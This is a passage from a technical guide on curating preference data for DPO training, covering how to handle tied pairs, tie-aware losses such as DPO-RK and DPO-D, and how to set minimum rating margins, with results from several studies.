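*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback Binarized in which the prompt asks what Ninette de Valois did professionally. Both answers call her a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet in London, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5. The chosen answer also ends with "Confidence: 95%". This addition earned no extra points, but it is the most visible difference for DPO to learn from.

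Tied pairs are common. Guo and colleagues found equal scores in 17.0% of the 383,000 pairs that UltraFeedback's answers can form. They also found them in 12.1% of the binarised version, which would be about 7,400 of its 61,100 training pairs. In a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people can vote for a tie, 29.4% of the votes were ties.

### Equal scores, close scores and split opinions

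A script can find exact ties if the dataset still has its scores. Exact ties partly reflect the scale, since a judge that gives only whole points will give tied scores more often than one that also uses half points. A failed judgement can also look like an exact tie, as it did in Argilla's code for the Orca pairs, so the curator has to remove those cases first.

In a near-tie, the scores differ by less than the judge's error. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives examples from Anthropic-HH, where the labellers had no tie option. In one, a person asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen reply asks what kind of running they are interested in, and the rejected reply asks what kind of program they want. Ten reward models put the chosen reply ahead by 0.0027 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the label could just as well have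 been reversed.

To estimate a judge's error, a curator can have it score a few hundred answers twice. If repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two answers has one of about 0.7, and an order based on a gap of 0.3 is close to a guess. (How large a margin to require of the pairs that aren't ties is a separate decision.)

Annotators can also split evenly even when each has a firm opinion. Guo and colleagues show two answers about the height of Mount Everest, one with only the figure and one with a paragraph of geography and history. A Chatbot Arena user saw no obvious difference between them, but a larger group might well divide into people who want the short answer and people who want the background, in which case the pair would be a tie only on average.

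A few votes on one pair can't separate these cases. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* divides the difference in rewards by a noise level for the prompt before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. A difference of 0.4 with a noise level of 1 gives the better answer a 60% chance of winning, and so does a difference of 1.2 with a noise level of 3. A small network estimates the noise level from features of the prompt. On 800 prompts, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained this way beat plain DPO 65.3% of the time according to a reward model, compared with 56.6% when every prompt had the same noise level. This is evidence that contested prompts should be handled differently, but it is indirect, because the network may have picked up other differences between prompts and the method learns only from pairs with a preferred answer.

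Asking a language model whether two answers are equally good doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on the model. Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two models about the more than 160,000 pairs in Anthropic-HH. Llama 3 70B found 847 ties, while Qwen2 72B found 3,553, about four times as many. Both models found a far smaller share of ties than the 29.4% from Chatbot Arena, even allowing for the difference between the two collections.

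### Dropping the tie without losing the prompt

Most developers drop ties. According to Chen and colleagues, the Llama 3 team's DPO training used only pairs whose chosen answer was labelled better or significantly better, and the Qwen2 team had a reward model pick the best and worst of several answers.

Dropping a tied pair doesn't have to mean losing the prompt. Suppose the four answers to an UltraFeedback prompt score 8.5, 8.5, 6 and 4, and binarisation has paired the two best. The curator can pair either of them with the 6 or the 4 instead. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to reframe how people explain events, pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates for each prompt, breaking ties at random, and then requires a gap of at least 0.5. The minimum gap removes any tied pair, so the random choice only decides which of several equally scored answers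 to use.

*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into the loss. It sorts all the answers to a prompt into layers, with tied answers in the same layer. Two tied answers add nothing to the loss as a pair, but each is still compared with the answers in other layers. The method did better than pairwise training on reasoning and program synthesis, where exact ties are common because many answers are simply right or wrong. Neither approach helps with a dataset like the Orca pairs, which has only two answers per prompt.

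### Breaking ties at random

A curator can also keep the tie and toss a coin for the chosen answer. The expected DPO loss at an implicit reward margin $m$ is then

$$L(m)=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is 0.693 at $m=0$, 0.813 at $m=1$ or $-1$, and 2.018 at $m=4$ or $-4$. Its slope is $\sigma(m)-\tfrac12$, which is zero only at $m=0$. Any margin the model develops on tied pairs therefore raises the loss, and training pulls the model back towards the reference model. This fixes only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both can still rise or fall together.

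Chen and colleagues explain the effect through the model that fits the true preferences perfectly. If annotators prefer $y_w$ with probability $\gamma$, that model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\gamma=0.5$, the last factor is 1 and the ratio doesn't change. But a set of "ties" with a slight common lean is not neutral, because the formula is very sensitive to $\gamma$. With $\beta=0.1$, a lean of 55 to 45 multiplies the ratio by 7.4, and a lean of 60 to 40 multiplies it by 58.

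Labelling tied pairs by coin toss also works only on average. Each pair gets one label, and its loss keeps falling as the margin grows in the labelled direction, so a large model that sees the data several times can memorise the random labels. Including each tie twice, once in each order, prevents this because the opposite labels keep the margin near zero. Some training software also accepts a soft label of 0.5, which gives the same loss without the duplicate.

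### What a fixed rule teaches

Some curators break ties by a rule, such as always choosing the stronger model's answer, but this is the worst of the simple options. Among tied pairs, quality doesn't explain which answer is chosen, so the only consistent difference between chosen and rejected answers is the one the rule selects for. If GPT-4's answer is chosen in every tie with a smaller model, the tied pairs train the new model to write like GPT-4, including its usual openings, formatting and length. A rule that always picks the shorter answer trains the model to be brief. By the formula above, a rule that favours one style in even 60% of ties can shift the model a long way.

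A dataset can also have a tie-breaking rule by accident. Code that sorts answers by score and takes the first one breaks ties by storage order, so if the file always lists the models in the same order, one of them wins every tie. To check for this, the curator can count how often each of two models supplied the chosen answer in their tied pairs. With 7,400 ties, random tie-breaking would keep each model's share within about 1.2 percentage points of 50% in 95% of cases. The curator can also count how often the chosen answer was the longer one, or the one with more lists.

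A fixed rule for breaking ties makes sense when the curator wants the trait it favours. A curator who wants shorter answers can reasonably mark the shorter answer in a tied pair as preferred, as long as they treat this as training for brevity and measure its effect on length.

### Giving ties their own probability

Statisticians solved a version of this problem decades ago for taste tests and sports results, by adding a third outcome to the Bradley-Terry model. In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper reasoned that a judge has a threshold of perception. Let $d$ be the true difference in reward between two answers. The judge perceives $d$ plus some random noise and declares a winner only if the result exceeds a threshold $\alpha$ in either direction. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, as in the Bradley-Terry model, then

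$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{loss})=\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

and the tie gets the remaining probability, which simplifies to

$$P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

With $\alpha=\log 3\approx 1.1$, two equal answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. With $\alpha=0$, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Roger Davidson proposed a different extension in 1970. Davidson wanted the odds of a win against a loss to depend only on the two rewards, as they do in the original model but not in Rao and Kupper's, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of a win and a loss. The three outcomes then stand in the proportion

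$$\text{win}:\text{loss}:\text{tie}=e^{d/2}:e^{-d/2}:2\nu$$

where $\nu$ controls how common ties are. At $\nu=1$, equal answers again tie half the time, and the formulas become simple:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(d/2)^2,\qquad P(\text{tie})=2\,\sigma(d/2)\,\sigma(-d/2)$$

Two independent Bradley-Terry judges, each seeing half the difference, would produce these same probabilities if the response they both preferred won and any disagreement counted as a tie.

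Chen and colleagues turned both models into DPO losses by replacing $d$ with the implicit reward margin $m$. A pair labelled as a win adds $-\log P(\text{win})$ to the loss, and a pair labelled as a tie adds $-\log P(\text{tie})$. They call the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. In both, the gradient differs from DPO's only in the pair's weight, which is now

| Label | DPO-RK | DPO-D with $\nu=1$ |
|---|---|---|
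| Win | $\beta\,\sigma(\alpha-m)$ | $\beta\,\sigma(-m/2)$ |
| Tie | $\beta\,[\sigma(\alpha-m)-\sigma(\alpha+m)]$ | $\beta\,[\sigma(-m/2)-\tfrac12]$ |

(The paper's own versions leave out the factor $\beta$.) A positive weight widens the margin and a negative one narrows it. With $\alpha=\log 3$ and in units of $\beta$, the weights are:

| Implicit reward margin | DPO, any pair | DPO-RK, win | DPO-RK, tie | DPO-D, win | DPO-D, tie |
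|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.52 | −0.37 | 0.38 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.94 | 0.12 | −0.38 |

At the start of training, when every margin is zero, ties have no effect under either variant. Once the clear pairs have moved the model, ties limit further movement, more strongly under DPO-RK. On clear pairs, DPO-RK is offset DPO with a constant offset $\alpha$, so any gain it shows could come from that offset as well as from the ties.

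DPO-D at $\nu=1$ needs almost no new code. Its loss on a win is $-2\log\sigma(m/2)$, and on a tie it is $-\log\sigma(m/2)-\log\sigma(-m/2)$ plus a constant. Since $m$ is proportional to $\beta$, training with this loss is equivalent to plain DPO with half the $\beta$ on a dataset that contains every clear pair twice and every tie once in each order.

### How forced choices weaken clear preferences

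Annotators who may not declare a tie have to pick something, and Liu, Ge and Zhu prove that this distorts what a model learns from all pairs. They assume that people follow the Rao-Kupper model and choose at random when they see no difference. An answer then wins with probability $P(\text{win})+\tfrac12P(\text{tie})$, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices learns the difference

$$\hat d=d+\log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-d}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-d}},\qquad \theta=e^{\alpha}$$

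The added term always has the opposite sign to $d$. With $\theta=3$ and a true difference of 1, the better answer wins 47.5% of the time, loses 10.9% and ties 41.5%. Settling the ties by coin toss gives it 68.3% wins and 31.7% losses, so the model learns a difference of 0.77. At this $\theta$, small differences shrink by 25%, and large ones shrink by at most 0.51.

Forced choices on tied pairs pull the trained model towards the reference model, an effect that some call bias and others call regularisation. Under Davidson's model with $\nu=1$, this is harmless because the forced choices halve every inferred reward difference, which the curator can undo by halving $\beta$.

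For datasets without tie labels, Liu, Ge and Zhu subtract an estimate of the bias during training. A Pythia-2.8B model trained with this correction beat its plain DPO counterpart in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen. They also trained on the ties that the two judges had labelled. The tie-aware loss's advantage over DPO grew with the share of ties and was largest when the data contained only ties. But on ties alone, the tie-aware loss has a zero gradient from the first step, so the model should barely have changed. This suggests that training on ties with plain DPO was worse than not training at all, which supports dropping ties as much as modelling them.

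### The Cambridge experiments

Chen and colleagues tested these losses on translation and summarisation. For Chinese to English, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence from BLOOMZ-mt-7b and scored them with BLEURT, a learned measure of how close a translation is to a human one. For each sentence, they paired the best and worst translations as a clear preference, and the two different translations with the closest scores as a tie. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind, and the same method gave about 800 of each for French to English.

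The summaries came from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons but no tie labels. The researchers trained a Pythia-2.8B model on the whole dataset with DPO and measured the implicit reward margin of every pair. For each post, they relabelled the pair with the smallest margin as a tie, which produced about 14,000 ties, or 15% of the pairs. To test the labels, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in all the tied pairs and trained again. The win rate against human summaries went from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference of six summaries out of 256, so the original order of these pairs carried little information.

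The table shows each method's best score and the KL divergence at which the method reached it. It leaves out one DPO run that scored higher on BLEURT by writing translations three times too long.

| Training | Chinese–English, BLEURT | KL | Summaries, win rate | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, clear pairs and ties | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
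| DPO-RK, clear pairs and ties | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| DPO-D, clear pairs and ties | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

Adding ties to plain DPO lowered the best score on both tasks, but it kept the model closer to its reference at most settings. In the translation runs with $\beta=0.7$, for example, the KL divergence fell from 44.1 to 13.3. A curator can also reduce the divergence by raising $\beta$, and this worked better than adding ties in the summarization runs. Plain DPO on clear pairs had a win rate of 63.7% there at a divergence of 10.0, compared with 57.4% at 17.2 when ties were added.

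The variants did better than both. On the summaries, at a divergence of about 12.5, DPO-RK won 68.0% and DPO-D won 67.6%. On translation, they matched plain DPO's best score at less than half its divergence. The translation result is more reliable, because the four-point gap on the summaries amounts to about 11 of 256, with one training run per setting.

The French results are less favorable to the special losses, which were unstable with only 800 ties, while plain DPO handled the ties well. BLEURT scores were nearly the same for all methods, at 76.4 to 76.6, but scores on BLEU, which counts matching words and phrases, differed widely. At $\beta=1.2$, plain DPO scored 38.8 with clear pairs alone and 39.1 with ties added, while DPO-RK fell to 24.4 and wrote translations more than 50% too long. One DPO-D run, at $\beta=0.5$, scored 8.4 and produced text more than four times too long.

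DPO-D is plain DPO with half the $\beta$ and every tie in both orders, so comparing it with plain DPO trained with ties at half the $\beta$ isolates the effect of labelling ties in only one direction. The published tables allow nine such comparisons, and DPO-D scored higher in all of them. It led by 0.3 to 0.6 BLEURT points in the six translation cases, and by 1, 8 and 9 percentage points on the summaries. Labelling ties in one direction therefore lowered scores, although swapping the labels made little difference. Most of DPO-D's gain over plain DPO with ties probably comes from treating the two answers alike, which a curator can do by including each tie in both orders.

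Dropping ties can make a model's implicit rewards unreliable on tied pairs, a problem that task scores don't show. At $\beta=0.1$, the model trained only on clear translation pairs gave held-out ties an implicit reward margin with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 13.2. It often scored one of two equally good translations much higher than the other, in no consistent direction. Including ties in the training data reduced the standard deviation to 4.8 under plain DPO and 1.3 under DPO-RK. This matters if someone later uses the model's implicit rewards to label new pairs, because ties will be labelled as strong preferences.

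### Tests on chat data

Guo and colleagues ran the closest test on general chat. Their method, TODO (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization), uses the same loss as DPO-RK, with $\alpha=0.5$, so that equal answers tie about a quarter of the time. They trained SFT versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, of which 0 to 30% were exact ties. GPT-4 Turbo graded the models on MT-Bench.

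| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.69 | 6.74 |
| 10% | 6.35 | 6.62 | 6.52 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 6.20 | 6.41 | 6.73 | 6.91 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 6.24 | 6.71 | 6.69 |

TODO beat DPO in seven of the eight comparisons. The paper says it won all eight, but its chart shows DPO slightly ahead for Llama 3 with 30% ties. Mistral did best with no ties. TODO is then just DPO with a fixed offset, so its 0.28 lead over DPO there has nothing to do with ties. The size of the training set was fixed, so every tie replaced a clear pair. A curator deciding whether to delete ties from an existing dataset faces a different choice, because no clear pairs would replace them.

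Differences this small are hard to trust. In a separate set of runs on data without ties, changing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.85 to 5.44, a larger difference than any between the two methods in the table.

Mistral's results on six multiple-choice benchmarks suggest that including ties can keep training from moving the model too far. Plain DPO without ties lowered the model's average from 69.3 to 66.2. With 10% and 20% ties, the average rose to 70.6 and 70.8, but with 30% it fell to 65.6. $\beta$ was only 0.01, which leaves a model unusually free to drift from the reference model. Similarly, training on UltraFeedback using TODO with $\alpha=0.8$ diverged without ties but not with 20% ties. The Llama 3 averages stayed between 70.4 and 71.1 regardless of the method or share of ties.

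The same paper also reports results for Mistral trained on Chatbot Arena votes, where people declare the ties. With 17% ties, the MT-Bench score rose from 5.50 to 5.71 under plain DPO and from 5.52 to 5.83 under TODO. In the same series of tests, 20% ties on UltraFeedback lowered the DPO score from 5.94 to 5.55 and raised the TODO score from 5.85 to 5.96. Ties declared by people may be more informative than equal scores from GPT-4, but these differences are no larger than those produced by a small change in $\alpha$.

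Guo and colleagues attribute their gains to the model learning the content and format of both tied answers, but braking is the simpler explanation. The loss can't train the model to imitate both answers, because its gradient on a tie either raises the likelihood of one and lowers that of the other, or is zero.

Reward models give cleaner evidence that ties carry information. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained two small reward models on 32,768 pairs labeled by a much larger one. They gave ties a soft label of 0.5 and varied their share. The Gemma 2B model picked the better answer in 93.6% of held-out pairs when trained without ties, and in 95.3% when half the training pairs were ties. The Llama 1B model went from 92.2% to 93.4%. On RewardBench, an outside test, accuracy moved up or down by about a point or less in most cases. Replacing half the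 clear pairs with ties therefore did almost no harm to accuracy, and it made the models far less overconfident. With ties alone they learned nothing, and the loss stopped at 0.6931, the value the coin-toss formula gives at zero.

Liu, Pan and colleagues argue against using the Rao-Kupper model for tied pairs because it adds a parameter to tune and doesn't extend easily to grades such as "slightly better", and because a reward model only needs to rank answers, not predict ties. Soft labels also show how opinions are split, which a third "tie" category hides. For example, if three of four annotators prefer an answer, the label is 0.75. The researchers suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer, so that the words match the numbers.

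### When to drop and when to keep

For a dataset like UltraFeedback, which has plenty of pairs and is scored by an LLM judge, dropping ties is the sensible default. Plain DPO usually does slightly worse with ties than without, more pairs are easy to get from the judge, and re-pairing the responses keeps most of the prompts. Dropping ties also needs no change to the training code, so the results are easier to compare with other people's.

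The case for keeping ties is stronger when people have labelled the data. At the Chatbot Arena rate, dropping ties discards nearly three in ten judgements that someone made or paid for. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which discusses noisy pairs in general, accepts that filtering out similar answers can help DPO, but argues that the fault lies with the DPO objective, which fails to extract the information they may still hold. Keeping ties is also worth trying when the model drifts too far during training and a higher $\beta$ reduces performance too much. Signs of drift include answers growing much longer, or KL divergence climbing without a better win rate.

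A curator who keeps tied pairs should either include each one twice, once in each order, or give it a soft label. To match DPO-D, the clear pairs must also be included twice, or each tie will count twice as much as a clear pair. A curator who prefers DPO-RK or TODO should also run that method on the clear pairs alone, because the offset by itself may account for the gain.

When annotators split on a pair, the curator should read the prompt before deciding what to do with it. If they disagree because the request is vague or both answers are bad, the pair should be dropped regardless of the votes. If they disagree because people want different things, a label of 0.5 trains the model to keep the reference model's balance between the two answers, which is arbitrary. A curator who knows which group the model is for should instead collect that group's votes and use them as the label.

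## Setting a minimum rating margin

Once a curator has dropped the ties, the remaining pairs in a dataset like UltraFeedback have rating margins from half a point to eight or nine points. Since the DPO loss ignores these differences, the usual way to favour wide margins is a filter that keeps a pair only if the two scores differ by at least a threshold $t$. Many curators add a quality floor $q$, which removes pairs with a poor chosen answer, and some add an upper limit $u$ on the margin. If the chosen answer scores $s_w$ and the rejected one $s_l$, a pair stays when

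$$s_w-s_l\ge t,\qquad s_w\ge q,\qquad s_w-s_l\le u$$

On a scale from 1 to 10, a margin of 6 is possible only if the chosen answer scores at least 7, so raising the minimum margin $t$ also tends to raise the average quality of the chosen answers. An experiment that varies only $t$ can't separate the effect of larger margins from the effect of better chosen answers.

### The thresholds behind LLM-jp-4

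In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) applied such filters to data for a family of Japanese and English models. They sampled four answers to each prompt from the model they were about to train, had the open model gpt-oss-120b score them, and paired the best with the worst. General prompts used whole-number helpfulness scores from 1 to 10, and they kept a pair if the best score was above 6 and the margin was at least 2. For safety prompts, scored from 1 to 5, the best score had to be above 3 and the margin at least 1. They also removed pairs in which one final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left about 155,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,000 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

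The two margins are about equally strict relative to their scales, each covering roughly a quarter of the range. But with whole-number scores, a minimum margin of 1 removes only exact ties, so the safety filter relies mainly on its quality floor.

Pairing the highest-scored of four answers with the lowest also widens the margin by chance. If a judge's repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 1 point, the scores of two equally good answers will differ by 2 points or more about 16% of the time. With four equally good answers, the highest and lowest scores will differ by that much about half the time. A threshold that works for two answers per prompt is therefore too low for the best and worst of four.

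A fixed threshold can also change the mix of tasks. For one set of math problems, the 8-billion-parameter model's training data includes 5,000 pairs of answers generated with low reasoning effort and 5,000 with medium effort, but only 874 with high effort. More reasoning probably made the four answers more alike in quality, so few prompts produced a 2-point gap, though the length limits may also have removed some pairs.

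### Narrow margins under plain DPO

Pang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for a minimum margin. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating margin, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with DPO. AlpacaEval win rates, both raw and length-controlled, dropped as the margins narrowed. With narrow margins, the training loss also fell more slowly and the model separated chosen from rejected answers less clearly.

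The samples were equal in size, so the number of pairs can't explain the result. Unreliable labels could explain it, because a judge's random error reverses the order of close pairs more often. The quality of the chosen answers could too, because it tends to rise with the margin. Pang and colleagues favour a third explanation, likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less probable during training even though the model is learning to prefer it to the rejected answer.

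### How likelihood displacement works

A DPO step moves the model's parameters in the direction $g_w-g_l$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\text{chosen: } |g_w|^2-g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \text{rejected: } g_w\cdot g_l-|g_l|^2$$

If the gradients are orthogonal, their dot product is zero, and the chosen answer's probability rises while the rejected answer's falls. If the answers share most of their wording, the gradients point in nearly the same direction, so lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's. The table gives the changes when $g_w$ has length 1 and $g_l$ has length 1.2.

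| Cosine between the gradients | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.44 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | +0.40 | −0.84 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | −0.08 | −0.36 | 0.28 |

In the last row, both answers become less probable, but the difference between them grows, so the loss falls. The lost probability goes to unrated answers outside the pair, which may be worse than either.

It is less clear whether this happens more often in pairs with narrow rating margins. Two answers can get similar scores without having similar wording. When Pang and colleagues measured the distance between the two answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), the answers in pairs with narrow rating margins tended to be further apart. They suspect a weakness in the embedding model. Their training curves can't settle the question, because the loss, the accuracy and the implicit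 reward margin all depend only on the difference between the two answers.

Remedies aimed at displacement also failed in their tests. Plain DPO on UltraFeedback gave Llama 3 8B a length-controlled win rate of 9.4%. Filtering with CHES, a similarity score that other researchers designed to find pairs likely to cause displacement, lowered it to 8.1% with 90% of the pairs kept and 6.2% with half kept. Three modified losses meant to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling gave between 4.3% and 4.6%. Displacement may be real, but it may not be the main reason narrow margins do badly, and unreliable labels are a simpler explanation.

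### Using the closest pairs for SFT

Pang and colleagues argue against discarding the pairs with the narrowest margins. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the widest margin to the narrowest, trains with DPO on those with a margin of at least 0.5, and finishes with SFT on the chosen answers from the remaining 7,387 pairs. SFT doesn't use the rejected answers, so they can't lower the probability of the chosen ones. The table compares MixDPO with plain DPO, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests.

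| Model and training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 4.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 2.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 4.53 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

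MixDPO beat plain DPO everywhere except on Arena-Hard with Llama, where it scored almost four points lower. Pang and colleagues also tried stopping before the SFT stage, and reported that SFT clearly improved the length-controlled win rate while lowering the raw win rate only slightly. Most of the jump in the raw rate, from 16.8% to 36.7%, must therefore have come from earlier choices, such as sorting the pairs and keeping the closest ones out of DPO. The plain DPO models also came from another team's release, so their training settings may have differed.

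The 7,387 "small-margin" pairs are almost certainly exact ties. They make up 12.1% of the dataset, the same share that Guo and colleagues counted as having equal scores, and Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest margin between different scores. MixDPO at this threshold therefore runs DPO on every pair whose scores differ, then SFT on one answer from each tie.

Higher thresholds, which moved pairs with real but narrow margins into the SFT stage, made the results much worse. A threshold of 1 sent 18,653 pairs to SFT, and Llama's length-controlled win rate fell to 6.5%. A threshold of 1.5 sent 30,653 pairs, and the win rate fell to 3.8%, about where the model had started. SFT on all of the dataset's chosen answers, without any DPO, gave 0.3%. SFT on large numbers of UltraFeedback's chosen answers evidently works poorly, though Pang and colleagues suggest that a small amount at the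 end may help by shortening the model's answers.

These runs support keeping ties out of DPO and suggest another use for them. They don't show whether pairs with margins of 0.5 or 1 should go to SFT, be dropped, or stay in DPO.

### Where a wider margin stops helping

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that the pair with the widest margin stops being the best choice when a prompt has many answers to choose from. They sampled up to 200 answers per UltraFeedback prompt from the model itself and scored them with a reward model. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one worked less well, or no better, as the number of answers grew.

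To find out which pairs worked, they computed the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each prompt's 200 scores. They then picked the answers closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$, along with the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring answers. These seven answers form 21 pairings, and they trained each of four starting models separately on each pairing, producing 84 trained models.

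The best pairing was usually a chosen answer scoring $\mu+2\sigma$ with a rejected answer scoring $\mu-2\sigma$. It gave Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Narrowing the margin by using a rejected answer at $\mu+\sigma$, with the same chosen answer, gave only 34.6%. None of the 84 models did worse than its starting model.

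The training loss helps explain the pattern. It hardly moved when the highest-scoring answer was paired with one at $\mu+2\sigma$, because the two were too alike to tell apart. It fell furthest when the highest was paired with the lowest, but that model wasn't the best, which Xiao and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. DPO also gives an easy pair almost no weight once the model has separated it, so the model learns little more from it. The worst of 200 answers is also one the model rarely writes, so training it to avoid such answers has little effect on its usual output.

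Their final recipe takes the best of all the sampled answers as chosen and the worst of only five as rejected. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but if scores follow a normal distribution, it averages only $\mu-1.16\sigma$. The recipe's margin is still close to that of the best pairing, because the chosen answer is better:

| How the pair is formed | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average margin |
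|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of 5 | $\mu+1.16\sigma$ | $\mu-1.16\sigma$ | $2.3\sigma$ |
| Best of 200, worst of 5 | $\mu+2.75\sigma$ | $\mu-1.16\sigma$ | $3.9\sigma$ |
| Two standard deviations each way | $\mu+2\sigma$ | $\mu-2\sigma$ | $4.0\sigma$ |
| Best and worst of 200 | $\mu+2.75\sigma$ | $\mu-2.75\sigma$ | $5.5\sigma$ |

With this recipe, results improved steadily from 5 to 200 samples, apart from a slight drop at the end for Llama 3 8B Instruct. At 400 samples, that model reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when trained on the best and worst answers. Xiao and colleagues quote an earlier team's result of 48.2% for the same model, using DPO with five samples per prompt. Taking 80 times as many samples improved on that result by about one percentage point, so the recipe mostly prevents the harm done by extreme pairs.

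### The chosen answer matters more than the contrast

In theory, DPO needs some contrast between the chosen and rejected answers, but adding more soon stops helping. Pan and colleagues derived a DPO optimum that depends on the ratio of how often an answer appears as chosen to how often it appears as rejected. If a curator replaces bad rejected answers with terrible ones, this ratio hardly changes for answers like the chosen ones, because neither kind of rejected answer resembles them. The trained model should therefore stay about the same.

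They also analyse a case in which the chosen answers are fixed and the rejected ones come from the model as it trains. For a small $\beta$, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ stays close to one half, so the average gradient is roughly

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{chosen}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

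The second average is zero because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The first term is the gradient of SFT on the chosen answers. The rejected side contributes only a weak pull towards the reference model, which comes from the small deviations of the weight from one half. In this setting, the model learns almost entirely from the chosen answers, and the margin can shrink harmlessly as the model improves. In the paper's test on UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain SFT on the same chosen answers.

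That SFT result looks very different from the 0.3% in the MixDPO study. The two studies used different starting models, judges and chosen answers. Pan and colleagues picked the best of five answers per prompt, some of which came from newer models than those used for the original dataset.

For ordinary DPO, they ranked the five answers with a large reward model and varied one side of the pair at a time. The starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama after SFT, had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7%.

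| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5% |
| Best | Third | 34.2% |
| Best | Second | 33.6% |
| Second | Worst | 30.9% |
| Third | Worst | 26.7% |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8% |

Making the chosen answer better added 10.7 points, while making the rejected answer worse added 2.9. The effect of the rejected answer was in the same direction at every step on these prompts, but it had no clear direction on a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant.

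Improving the chosen answer against a fixed rejected one also widens the margin, so a further test measured the two effects separately. With the same chosen answers, raising the average reward gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points, and raising it from 1.3 to 4.5 in another set added 0.8. With the gap held nearly constant, better chosen answers added 7.1 and 8.7 points.

Some of the advantage of wide margins in the MixDPO subsets therefore probably came from higher-quality chosen answers, which a quality floor would also provide. But a floor can't replace the margin, because quality helps only when there is a real difference between the answers to learn from. Pang and colleagues trained separately on 2,000 tied pairs of good answers and 2,000 tied pairs of bad ones, and the length-controlled win rates differed by less than a point for both Llama and Mistral.

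A high $t$ can lower the quality of the chosen answers that remain for some prompts, or remove prompts entirely. If every sampled answer to a prompt is good, no pair has a wide margin, so the filter drops the prompt. Pan and colleagues prove, in an idealised setting, that DPO can't raise the probability of a good answer that appears in none of the pairs. Real networks generalise from one answer to another, but if a curator filters out most of a task's pairs, the model must learn that task largely from data for other tasks.

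### Why one threshold doesn't suit every model

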